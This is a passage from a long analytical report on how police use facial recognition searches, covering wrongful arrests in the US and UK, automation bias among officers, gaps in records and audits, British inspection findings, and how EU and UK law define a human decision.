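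Fifteen of the 23 departments, or 65%, had made at least one such arrest, which does not mean that 65% of arrests lacked evidence. The share among all 40 departments could be anywhere from 38%, if none of the 17 with thin records had made such an arrest, to 80%, if all of them had. Departments that keep good records and hand them over may also be more careful than the rest. Even so, the finding makes it hard to dismiss the known wrongful arrests as the work of a few detectives who ignored a rule that others follow.

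An arrest without independent evidence may still be of the right person. The Post found four such arrests in Florence, Kentucky, where police also arrested Osorio. One of the four people had pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were pending. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended the practice, saying that officers must be allowed "to use common sense and available methods". Some departments told the Post that officers can tell for themselves whether two photographs show the same person, but the experiments on unfamiliar faces give good reason to doubt this.

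The Post also examined eight wrongful arrests and tallied five kinds of police error. Lazzaro (2025), in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*, repeats four of the tallies, and Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* gives all five.

| Failure | Cases out of eight |
|---|---|
| Did not check an alibi | 6 |
| Relied on problematic witness statements | 6 |
| Did not collect key evidence | 5 |
| Ignored the suspect's physical characteristics | 3 |
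| Ignored evidence that contradicted their theory | 2 |

Police most often failed at basic checks that require no expertise in facial recognition. A detective can ask an employer whether someone was at work without knowing how the software scores a match. The Post concluded that these checks would probably have cleared most of the eight before they were arrested.

### What the checks did in four arrests

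**Robert Williams.** Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A state police analyst had picked him from ninth place on a candidate list. Press reports that a further search, of an FBI database, returned no candidates, perhaps because the probe image was so poor, and that this result emerged only when Williams sued. In a 2023 deposition, the analyst explained her choice: "I loved his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips". A look-alike would share many of these features, however convincing such detail sounds.

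Police then showed a line-up to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had seen the thief only on video, so she was comparing the same images as the analyst. Nobody checked the location data on Williams's phone. The police realised their mistake when he held the thief's picture beside his own face, which was visibly broader. Michigan State Police told the Post that it relies on investigators to corroborate its leads. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to tighten its rules.

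In February 2023, six Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking, at home and in front of her children. Wessler reports that the warrant was based only on a face search and a witness who had picked her from a line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Yu and Wessler list this among the visible differences between wrongly arrested people and the suspects in the pictures. A comparison of faces could not have revealed the pregnancy, but the officers at her door could see it. They still arrested her, perhaps because they had a warrant and thought others had already confirmed that she was the suspect.

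The prosecutor dismissed the case a month later. Detroit's policy already required "further investigation" after a search, and a detective could reasonably have thought a line-up met that requirement. The city's police chief later acknowledged that going straight from a search to a line-up can taint the line-up, because police show the witness the person who looks most like the suspect.

**Jalil Richardson.** In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from a stranger in a supermarket car park that turned out to be stolen. Investigators ran footage of the seller through facial recognition software, which returned Richardson as an "85 percent match". A detective could easily misread that score as an 85% chance that Richardson was the seller. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed him at work during the sale, according to Reason's *He Spent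 Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*.

The only other investigative step Reason identifies is a line-up that police showed to the buyer and his brother. If both picked Richardson, the police may have felt they had two witnesses as well as a match, although by the calculation above the second witness would have added little. Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Florida before prosecutors dropped the charges. He lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

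The sheriff's office replied that facial recognition is one tool among many and that it would be wrong to assume it was "the deciding factor". Sheriff T.K. Waters had said the year before, about the Dillon case, that he would probably kick out of his office anyone who offered a facial recognition hit as probable cause. Both statements are technically compatible with what happened to Richardson, since the sheriff's investigators also had a line-up. Richardson says nobody contacted him or checked whether he had been in Florida, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

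Thames Valley Police defended Alvi Choudhury's arrest by pointing to the officers' own visual assessment. According to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*, Choudhury says the burglar looked about ten years younger than he does, with lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips and no facial hair. This is his own description, and some of the differences prove little, since a man can grow a beard and lighting changes how skin looks on CCTV. An officer who already believed the match could have explained those away, but the differences in age and nose should have been harder to dismiss.

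If its reply is accurate, the force kept the promise in its weakest sense. But the reply gives no evidence connecting Choudhury with the burglary apart from the resemblance. Storer, in *Who governs police AI?*, reports that Thames Valley has about 40 trained super-recognisers and that none of them saw the pictures before the arrest, according to Mike Neville, who trains them. Neville has an interest in forces using super-recognisers, but a force that relies on officers to compare faces has little reason not to consult those who are best at it.

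Choudhury's picture was in the database because police had mistakenly arrested him once before, in 2021.

### How many wrongful arrests are known

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler counted 14 people whom American police had wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. *Reason* later reported that the ACLU had counted at least 15, including Richardson.

The total depends on the definition. The ACLU's list includes Killinger, although a casino ran the system that flagged him. It leaves out Osorio and also Jason Vernau, who is one of the Post's eight. Miami police arrested Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after searching with a picture from a bank's camera. The software correctly identified the man in the picture, but the bank had sent the police the wrong clip, and Vernau had been there to cash a legitimate cheque for $1,500.

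A supermarket manager in Jacksonville was arrested in a similar case, which Biometric Update reported later in 2026. A sex offender had copied two photographs from the manager's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer. The search led to the manager, who had nothing to do with the messages. These three cases bring the total to 18, or 19 if one accepts the claims of Harvey Murphy, a Houston man whose lawsuit Wessler describes.

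Vernau and the manager are exceptions because even a perfect reviewer would have approved both face matches. Only evidence about the crime, such as the time of the bank transaction or the origin of the dating account, could have shown that police had the wrong man.

### What the known cases cannot show

Police and their supporters reply, Press reports, that wrongful arrests are very rare among the millions of searches police have run. The known cases cannot disprove this, because nobody knows how many arrests have followed a match. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1.5% of 1,000 arrests and 0.015% of 100,000. But the number of searches is also the wrong comparison, because most searches never lead to an arrest. Every search that returns nobody lowers the apparent error rate without testing any officer's judgement.

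Measuring how well the human check works requires knowing how many wrong names reached investigators and how many of those they rejected. A detective who receives a wrong name, learns that the man was at work and drops the enquiry has done what the police promised, but no newspaper reports it. Collections of wrongful arrests therefore leave out every case in which the human check succeeded.

They also leave out failures that nobody discovered. The Post found that only seven states have laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose the use of facial recognition, and that most departments don't have to report it. Randal Quran Reid, whom Georgia police arrested for thefts in Louisiana, learned about the search only because his lawyer heard an officer call him a "positive match", according to Press. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that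 officers often used wording that obscured the technology's role. In Reno, a detective concluded that Killinger's arrest was wrongful, but a superior ordered the detective not to write a report about it, according to court records.

The errors that come to light are probably the easiest to prove. Kimberlee Williams, Reid, Richardson, Dillon, Lipps and Osorio all lived in another state or hundreds of miles from the crime. Someone who lives three streets away and was at home alone has no such defence. Gatlin thought he had been with his family but couldn't be sure, because police did not approach him until eight months after the attack. Garvie reports that Parks considered pleading guilty because he feared a 20-year sentence. If he had, his case would look like a crime that facial recognition had solved.

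Seven of the Post's eight people are Black. Higher false-match rates for Black people and their share of police galleries may both have contributed, and investigators may have been quicker to believe a match to a Black suspect. A handful of cases selected by publicity cannot show how much each factor mattered.

### Crimes solved

Police can also point to serious crimes they might not have solved without the technology. In 2019, an American federal agent investigating child sexual abuse circulated a suspect's picture, and a colleague ran it through Clearview AI. The software found a man standing behind a company's stall in the background of a photograph from a bodybuilding exhibition. The agent phoned the company, which led the agent to Andres Rafael Viola. Press reports that prosecutors later presented other evidence, including images from his devices, and that he received a 35-year sentence.

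Police also used facial recognition to identify people who had stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. The Post notes that investigators also collected phone location data and social media posts, and that the inquiry produced more than 1,200 convictions. In both examples, police used the face search as their policies say they should, to decide whom to investigate. They then found evidence that incriminated the person whether or not the faces looked alike.

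These successes show that a search can be valuable, but they are selected examples, as the failures are. Totals are less selective but omit important details. The Metropolitan Police's count of suspects named by software, for instance, does not include how many of the names were right or what other evidence detectives found. To weigh the benefits against the harm, police would have to follow every match in a set to the end of its case.

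### Automation bias or poor detective work

Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* argues that the Post's findings show failures by the police and that the software mostly did its job. This is partly right, since most of the failures the Post counted are ordinary bad detective work, and detectives neglected alibis and steered witnesses before they had any software. But the technology is also partly responsible, because a search of millions of faces points a careless detective to an innocent person who looks like the culprit, possibly in another state, whom he would never otherwise have suspected.

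It is much harder to tell whether the detectives in these cases were careless because a computer had supplied the name. The best evidence for automation bias comes from cases in which they had contrary evidence, such as Killinger's licence and the bus driver's "no". Even there, other explanations are possible. Sawyer's investigators had the probation officer's statement, and they might have relied on it just as much if the name had come from an anonymous caller.

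Whether the Parks arrest shows automation bias may depend on whether police already had the DNA and fingerprint results. According to the Post, police arrested him even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene clearly pointed to someone else. On that account, the detectives preferred the match to better evidence, as automation bias predicts. According to Yu and Wessler, police did not wait for the results, so they may simply have been in a hurry.

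Wessler, a critic of the technology, says he does not know why the warnings on search results fail. He lists trust in computers, poor training, pressure to close cases, racism and a lack of consequences as possible reasons. A researcher could isolate the effect of trust in computers by giving detectives the same case file with a wrong suspect, telling some that the name came from facial recognition and others that it came from a tip, and recording how many in each group check the alibi.

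## Who made the decision, and what records and inspections show

Working out why police arrested the wrong person requires reconstructing who knew what, and when. Drew Harris promised that "identifiable and accountable personnel" would make every decision, and in most of the known cases police could probably name everyone who handled the match. Identifying who was responsible for confirming the suspect's identity is often harder, especially when one agency ran the search, another investigated and a third made the arrest.

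### Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon

In 2025, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false military identity card to take money from banks. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a facial recognition search, which led to Angela Lipps, a woman in Tennessee. A Fargo detective compared pictures of Lipps with the bank footage and concluded that she was the woman they were looking for. US marshals arrested her in Tennessee that July. She spent more than five months in jail before her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

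West Fargo's police said they had shared the name of a possible suspect and brought no charges of their own because they did not have enough evidence. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his department's leaders had not known about West Fargo's software and would not have let detectives rely on it. He acknowledged mistakes by his department, which denies legal wrongdoing.

These accounts are compatible. West Fargo may have passed on a lead, as the usual policy allows, and Fargo may have treated it as an identification. The marshals had a warrant, so they had little reason to ask how Fargo had found Lipps. The Fargo detective comes closest to being the person who decided she was a suspect, but the detective relied on a search that the department's leaders say they knew nothing about. An officer can hardly answer for the quality of a search without knowing which pictures the software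 compared or who else was on the list.

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in 2023. They searched a face database that the Pinellas County sheriff runs for agencies across Florida. The search returned Robert Dillon, who lived hundreds of miles away, as a 93% match. Witnesses picked him from a line-up, and Jacksonville Beach police obtained a warrant. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

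Pinellas County supplied the system but did not decide what to do about Dillon. T.K. Waters, the sheriff in neighbouring Jacksonville, holds that a facial recognition hit is not probable cause, which leaves the police who sought the warrant responsible. Dillon's lawyers also hold those police responsible in their lawsuit against the city of Jacksonville Beach. The officers had a line-up as well as a match, but a line-up that starts from a face search adds much less evidence than it seems to.

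A shared system also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. The agency that runs it can count searches but may never hear what happened to the people it returned as possible matches. The police who make the arrest find out when they have arrested the wrong person, but they see too few cases to know whether the mistake was unusual.

Several checks can be worse than one if each checker relies on the others. In an invented example, an officer who knows that nobody else will check rejects 80% of wrong candidates, so 20% get through. If a second officer is added and each relaxes and rejects only half, 25% get past both, even if their mistakes are independent. Similarly, West Fargo's police could expect Fargo to investigate, while Fargo's detectives could assume that West Fargo had a good reason to send the name.

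British police, too, divide the work between a trained operator and an investigating officer, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. Both may work for the same force, but the image they are looking at may come from another. The Police National Database holds records from all 43 forces in England and Wales, Police Scotland, the Police Service of Northern Ireland, the National Crime Agency and others, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*. One force can therefore keep a custody image it should have deleted, and may never learn that a second force matched it to a suspect and a third arrested the person in it. In Alvi Choudhury's case, Hampshire officers made the arrest for Thames Valley.

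### What a record would have to contain

Police promise that a human makes every decision, but investigators, courts and inspectors can check this only if police record what each person saw and decided. A list of names and times would show that people took part, but not what they contributed.

| The record should contain | It would allow someone to check |
|---|---|
| The probe image, before and after any editing | Whether the picture was good enough to search with |
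| Every search, with its gallery and threshold, including searches that returned nobody | Whether police kept searching until they got a name |
| The full candidate list, with similarity scores | Who else looked similar, and how the reviewer's choice ranked |
| The reviewer's name and reasons, written at the time | Whether the reviewer compared the faces in detail, and what differences he or she noticed |
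| The exact message to the investigator | Whether a "possible match" became an "identification" along the way |
| The other evidence for and against the suspect, with dates | Whether police had corroboration before the arrest or found it later |
| The name of whoever authorised the arrest, and what that person had seen | Who answers for the decision, and on what basis |

Several disputes described earlier depend on details of this kind. Accounts differ over whether New Jersey police had the DNA and fingerprint results when they arrested Nijeer Parks, and a dated record of the evidence would settle it. In Robert Williams's case, the FBI search that returned no candidates became known only because he sued. The analyst who chose him gave her reasons in a deposition three years after the arrest, when she already knew he was innocent. Reasons written before anyone knows whether a match is correct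 are better evidence of how a reviewer decided.

Even reasons recorded at the time of the review have limits. A reviewer can note a similar nose and hairline on a look-alike as easily as on the culprit, and reviewers may soon start filling in the form with stock phrases. A single file can show that a named officer approved the arrest and that police had other evidence, but it can't show whether the reviewer would have rejected the candidate without the software's suggestion. To study that, an analyst would need many files in which police later established whether the candidate was the culprit. The analyst could then check whether reviewers accepted more wrong candidates when the software had ranked them first. Some of any increase would come from closer resemblance, because the software ranks the best look-alikes highest.

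Keeping the full candidate list could also harm the people on it, because it links them in a police file to a crime that most of them had nothing to do with. A force could reduce this risk by storing reference numbers instead of photographs, restricting access and deleting the list once the case and any appeal are over. Deleting it straight after the search would protect those people's privacy, but would prevent a wrongly arrested person from showing that the software had returned a better match.

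### What inspectors found in Britain

In November 2025, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine retrospective facial recognition, partly because of bias in the national database's algorithm. The government wanted inspectors, with help from the Forensic Science Regulator, to look at whether the bias had affected anyone, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page.

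HMICFRS published its 58-page report, *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*, in November 2026. Inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026, LBC reports. The forces were the Metropolitan Police, British Transport Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria and Surrey. They include only six of the 43 territorial forces, and neither of the forces involved in Choudhury's arrest. The inspectors also used audit figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council and existing public opinion data.

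The inspectors found that experienced investigators generally understood the technology's limits and the need to corroborate a match, but less experienced investigators often did not. Some did not know that a result is intelligence that can guide an investigation, not evidence, or that they had to make further enquiries before taking enforcement action. In a small number of cases, the inspectors wrote, officers relied on the technology too heavily, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". Neither LBC nor the inspectorate's own announcement gives the number of cases or describes what the officers did.

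Biometric Update reports that investigators did not always corroborate potential matches before acting on them, and that less experienced investigators were more likely to request searches. The people who most often ask for a name are therefore the least likely to know what they are allowed to do with it. Most existing training and guidance is for the database operators who run the searches, and a force that trains only those operators does not reach the investigators who request them.

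The wider criticism was that forces often lacked the information to judge how well their officers were using the technology or what it added to investigations. Some had no local policy and relied on limited national guidance. Two forces made more than 25,000 requests each in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. Differences in force size and crime explain some of this gap, but without records of outcomes nobody can tell which forces search too much or too little.

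Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology's current use, drew attention to the missing records. According to the group, the report shows that people could wrongly become suspects without a documented reason. If so, a suspect's lawyer may be unable to find out whether a face search started the investigation, let alone who approved the match. The group also says that officers have been treating a "probability score" as evidence. The officers did make a mistake, but the group's term is also slightly wrong, because a similarity score is not a probability. Someone who takes it for one will trust a high score too much, even while treating the match as uncertain.

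Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the Police National Database for the National Police Chiefs' Council, told LBC that police were already working on the areas the inspectors had identified, including training and performance monitoring. She also repeated that the technology "provides investigative leads, not evidence". The inspectors did not dispute this official rule, but they found that some investigators who were supposed to apply it did not know it.

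### Audits of one search in a hundred

On the council's figures, only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales (28%) demonstrably met the national requirement to audit 1% of their search records. Some of the 22 forces with incomplete or missing returns may have done the audits but not reported them properly.

Even with full compliance, audits would be a weak check on small forces. Suppose officers mishandle 2% of searches and the auditor always notices when a file shows it. In a force that makes 1,000 searches a year, the auditor reads ten files and has an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong. With about 5,000 searches, the auditor reads 50, and the chance falls to 36%. With 25,000 searches, it is under 1%. Smaller forces could audit a larger share of their searches, or auditors could concentrate on the ones that led to an arrest.

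An auditor who relies on the file can also miss a wrong match. If a reviewer approved a look-alike and the investigator wrote "match confirmed", the file may show no sign of the error. To catch it, the auditor would have to compare the faces again, preferably without knowing the first reviewer's answer, or find out whether the person was the culprit.

### What users told the Home Office

The Home Office published its survey of database users alongside the inspection. Most respondents could not recall any recent training, and about a third did not know that a match falls short of the legal requirement for evidence of identification.

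These users have access to the national database, so the confusion is not limited to outsiders. But "wrong or unsure" combines people who pose different risks, because an officer who is unsure may ask someone, while one who wrongly believes that a match is evidence has no reason to ask.

Only 13% of eligible users replied, so the survey cannot give a reliable figure for all of them. The share without recent training could be anywhere from about 8%, if everyone who did not answer had it, to about 95%, if none of them did. Neither extreme is likely. People interested in the technology may have been more willing to reply, in which case the rest probably know less, but busy specialists may also have ignored the survey. The training question also relied on memory, so some users may have forgotten a short online course. However, a course that users forget within a year is unlikely to have changed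 how they compare faces.

### Ignorance of the rule or automation bias

The inspection and the survey provide good evidence that some officers do not know the rules, which is a different problem from automation bias. An investigator who thinks a match is legally sufficient may stop looking for other evidence without any special trust in computers, just as he might after a signed confession. Another investigator can know the rule and still give the match too much weight when an alibi contradicts it. Better training on the rule should help the first investigator but may do little for the second, since the students in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment could not ignore the computer's labels even after the researchers told them to.

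Inspectors can establish that investigators failed to corroborate a match, and they can learn what the investigators believed about the technology by interviewing them. To attribute the failure to automation bias, inspectors would also need to know what the same investigators would have done with a name from another source. They could have compared case files that started with a face search to similar ones that started with a witness, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that they did.

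Files also show little about the checks that worked. When a reviewer rejects every candidate, or an investigator drops a suspect after one phone call, there may be little for an inspector to read. A sample of arrests would therefore miss these cases, as the list of known wrongful arrests does. Relying on interviews might make the human check look better than it is, because an officer who approves whatever the software ranks first is unlikely to say so and may not realise he does it.

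The same gaps in the records help explain why the inspectors could not answer the government's question about bias. To find out whether the algorithm had contributed to a wrongful arrest, they would have needed to know which arrests followed a match, which of those were wrong, and whether a less biased algorithm would have returned someone else. They could not establish with certainty that it had contributed to any wrongful arrests, but because the records were incomplete, this is weak evidence that it had not.

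### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO, the data protection regulator, checks whether police handle personal information lawfully, and treats an officer's judgement mainly as one of the safeguards. In August 2025 it announced its first audit, of South Wales and Gwent police together (ICO, 2025). It then audited the Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester forces. Its staff read policies, interviewed people, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. The forces took part voluntarily.

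The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* found that forces had generally identified and documented a lawful basis, and had taken care not to use more data than they needed in live deployments. The regulator also found inconsistent compliance and says significant improvements are still needed. Its audits produced 107 recommendations, and forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

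Compliance was better for live recognition than for retrospective searches, even though live cameras attract most of the controversy. Live deployments are planned events with a commander, a watchlist, and a start and finish time, so responsibility is easier to assign. Retrospective searches are routine desk work spread across a force and many investigations.

Greater Manchester Police received the worst rating in the group, "limited" assurance for its retrospective searches. The force had no policy for using the national database and had not defined the roles of the people involved. This affects whether the person who made a decision is "identifiable". A login record can show who ran a search, but if the force has never decided who compares the faces and who looks for other evidence, each person can reasonably say that the job was someone else's. The force also used the national database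 often, making 5,290 searches in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*.

The audit of the Metropolitan Police had similar results. The ICO rated both kinds of search "reasonable", the rating it gives when procedures exist but need improvement. Biometric Update reports that it made 11 recommendations on live recognition and 18 on retrospective searches, including all three marked "urgent". The auditors said the force's data protection officer, who is supposed to oversee how it handles personal information, appeared "detached from the oversight and management" of retrospective searches. They also could not confirm that investigators were following the rules on how long to keep probe images.

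Staff told the auditors that they search the national database only when the Met's own system fails to find a match, but the force had not documented this process properly. The order of the searches affects how likely a match is to be the culprit. Suppose the culprit is in the national database in 50 of 100 cases, and the Met's own system finds him in 35 of those. Staff then take the other 65 cases to the national database, where the culprit is present in only 15, or 23%, compared with 50% if they had searched it first. The second search is therefore more likely to return only strangers. An investigator who receives a name from it should know that the first search failed, which depends on staff recording it.

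The ICO's ratings are weak evidence of how well officers compare faces. A force could keep excellent records of its searches, delete every image on time and still forward look-alikes. The published documents also give little detail. Computer Weekly reported that the summary of the South Wales and Gwent audit gave the priority of each recommendation and the type of search it applied to, but no specifics. The forces welcomed that audit as independent assurance. Their spokesman added that the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales, which may be true, but a data protection audit does not confirm it.

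Fraser Sampson, formerly Britain's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was struck by how familiar the ICO's requests were, and points out in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards* that many of them restate what the law already requires. The ICO wants staff to understand their roles, and forces to keep clear records of the information they use, where it came from and who receives it. It also wants clear senior oversight, which Local Government Lawyer highlighted in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* when the ICO published its findings in August 2026. Some forces did not have facial recognition as a regular item at the meetings where senior officers would oversee its use.

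Essex Police identified possible risks of inaccuracy and bias before the auditors arrived and paused its live deployments, according to ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The pause shows that senior officers can take responsibility for the system as a whole, which an officer judging a single alert cannot do. The force had published a record of one wrong alert in more than 383,000 scans, so the pause also suggests that it did not think a low count of known errors ruled out those risks.

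### What inspectors found in the technology's favour

HMICFRS considers retrospective searches a valuable and proportionate tool when police use them appropriately, and did not recommend that police stop using them. Kathryn Stone, the inspector who presented the report, said the technology had "transformed suspect identification". Officers no longer have to compare images by hand and can get results in seconds. They can also use the searches to identify missing people and the dead.

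Face searches can also protect privacy in one way. The inspectors found that they have reduced the need for police to circulate pictures of unidentified suspects widely, including through media appeals. A public appeal exposes the person in the picture to everyone who sees it, and callers can also name the wrong person. A fair comparison would set the errors of face searches against those of the methods they replace, but no force appears to have the figures.

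The inspectors found that the public generally supports retrospective searches. The ICO's research found that support for police facial recognition depends on whether it is accurate, unbiased and respectful of privacy. When asked about regulation, 53% of people named accuracy among the most important factors, 35% named proper training for officers and 33% named safeguards against bias. Many of them presumably assume that officers receive regular training, but most of the database users in the Home Office survey could not remember receiving it.

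Evidence that the technology solves more crimes was harder to find. The inspectors said forces "couldn't clearly show performance improvements", and they think some may not be making full use of it. HMICFRS had urged police to search more often in an earlier report, when they ran about 250,000 searches a year. The missing records therefore weaken the case both for and against the technology. A force that followed each match to its outcome could count the offenders it had caught and the wrong names its reviewers had let through.

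A count of matches reveals little by itself. Police Scotland made 4,006 searches in 2023–24, most of them in the national database, and recorded 81 positive matches, or about 2%. The low rate could mean that reviewers are strict, that most culprits are not in the gallery, or that the probe images are poor. A software fault may also be part of the reason. Computer Weekly reported that it had stored many Scottish custody pictures at too small a size for the database to search. An officer who took "no match" to mean that a suspect had no police record could therefore have been wrong, with no sign of the fault on the screen.

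Stone said that forces must be able to show that "decisions are still subject to human judgment". The inspectors made 16 recommendations, and want every force to have a policy by mid-2027. The National Police Chiefs' Council has until the end of that year to set out what information forces must collect about their searches. The Home Office has the same deadline for the new national facial recognition system. Unless forces start keeping better records sooner, they will have little to compare the new system with, and won't be able to tell whether any fall in wrong arrests is due to a better algorithm or to more careful officers.

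## What the law counts as a human decision

Even a police force with perfect records would need to know how much human involvement the law requires. European data protection law addresses this mostly through a rule about decisions in which no human takes part, so the rule's scope depends largely on the minimum a person must do to count as taking part.

### The word "solely"

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs how police and prosecutors use personal data. Article 11 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A country may allow such decisions by law, but that law must give the person at least a right to human intervention. Decisions based on especially sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone, also need suitable safeguards. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018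 puts the directive into Irish law.

An arrest clearly affects someone enough for Article 11 to apply if the decision is solely automated, as it would be if software matched a face and issued the arrest order itself. If an officer looks at the match and then orders the arrest, the decision probably isn't solely automated. In that case the police don't need a special law or the safeguards that come with it, though other data protection rules still apply. A nominal human step can therefore take a system outside Article 11, even if the officer never disagrees with the software.

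The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar rule for most organisations other than police. In joint guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities warn these organisations not to fabricate human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and do more than make a token gesture.

This would catch an officer whose superiors expect him to approve every match. It's less useful against automation bias, because a biased reviewer may have full authority to reject a candidate and sincerely believe he has compared the faces. The guidelines describe what a reviewer must be able to do, and a court could check most of that from a job description and a training record, but those documents wouldn't show how many wrong candidates the reviewer accepts.

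### When the score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice took a stricter view of human involvement in December 2023, in a case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision.

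The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not use the rule against SCHUFA, and the lender usually could not explain a score it had not calculated.

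The SCHUFA judgment interprets Article 22 of the GDPR, which does not cover police investigating crimes. A court might well read Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive the same way because its wording is so similar, but the judgment did not decide that. Whether its reasoning applies to a police match depends on how heavily officers rely on the match and what they do to the person as a result.

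Officers often act on live alerts. Essex officers intervened after 57 of 61 alerts (93%), close to the lenders' "almost all", and officers in the early London trials acted on 62%. By contrast, Police Scotland recorded positive matches in only about 2% of its retrospective searches.

But when software is usually right, a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that officers depend on it. A careful officer would agree more often with more accurate software, and so would look less independent by that measure. Officers' responses to wrong alerts reveal more. In the recent deployments described earlier, officers approached 16 of the 20 people whom the software had wrongly flagged.

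Those approaches may not affect people seriously enough for Article 11 to apply. Asking a passer-by for his name is a minor intrusion, though holding him for half an hour may not be. An arrest after a retrospective search is much more serious, but by then a reviewer and an investigator have usually considered the match. Officers therefore seem to rely on the software most directly where the consequences are smallest, which makes the SCHUFA argument harder to apply to either kind of search.

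The argument is strongest when an arrest is based only on the match and an officer's agreement that the faces look alike. A court would then have to decide whether the officer's comparison of the same two pictures was a separate decision. The gap in protection could also reappear if one agency ran the search and another made the arrest, since each could say the other was responsible.

Even if a court extended SCHUFA to the police, the ruling would not ban face searches, but the police would need a law that authorised the automated decision and gave suspects a right to human intervention. They would probably answer that a human already intervenes in every case. In practice, a suspect would gain the right to demand that someone reconsider the match, ideally after seeing the suspect's own evidence.

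### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain has written a version of the guidelines' warning into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act applies this test to the police by amending the part of the Data Protection Act 2018 that covers law enforcement.

The law restricts automated police decisions that have an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant one. These restrictions do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. If nobody is, and the decision uses sensitive data, which includes biometric identification, police need the explicit consent of the person affected or a law that requires or authorises the decision. They must also tell that person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and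 contest it.

Police can set aside those safeguards for reasons such as avoiding harm to an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A human may therefore become involved only after the initial decision, which does not fit a promise that a human makes every decision. The exemption matters little for British face searches as police describe them, because an operator and an investigating officer are both supposed to check the match before anyone acts.

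The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates someone's behaviour, reliability or other personal aspects. This helps with software that predicts who will reoffend, but it may not help with a face match, which estimates whether two pictures show the same person and need not evaluate anything about them. Ministers can also make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could set a demanding standard or declare that a brief check on a screen is enough.

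Suppose two reviewers have the same rank, training and authority to reject a candidate, but one rejects nine of ten wrong candidates and the other rejects none. In ordinary language, only the first contributes anything to the decision. But the Act does not require police to measure this difference, and without a measurement both reviewers would probably count as meaningfully involved.

British arrest law puts more weight on the individual officer. To arrest someone without a warrant in England and Wales, a constable generally needs reasonable grounds to suspect that person and to believe the arrest is necessary. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary*, a 1996 case from Northern Ireland, the House of Lords held that the arresting officer must personally hold the suspicion. An order from a superior is not enough, although an officer may rely on what colleagues have told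 him.

This makes an identifiable person responsible for the arrest, but the officer's grounds can still be largely a match that someone else obtained. Alvi Choudhury is claiming damages from both Thames Valley Police, which matched him to the burglary, and Hampshire's force, which arrested him. According to Biometric Update, Thames Valley acknowledged to him in writing that bias in the technology may have led to his arrest. That is hard to reconcile with a decision based on the officers' own visual assessment, unless the assessment failed to correct the software.

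### What the EU AI Act requires of the person checking

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the human check more directly. It classes remote biometric identification, which covers the searches police use to name a stranger, as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by interpreting the output, disregarding it and stopping the system.

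The people who oversee the system must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it is the only one the Act names. The European Parliament had earlier warned, citing experiments, that people may trust AI more than their own judgement. The final text keeps the term but omits that explanation.

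The awareness requirement is modest. A supplier could perhaps meet it by putting a warning about automation bias above every candidate list, without making any reviewer more accurate. The computer's labels swayed the students in Fysh and Bindemann's study even after a warning.

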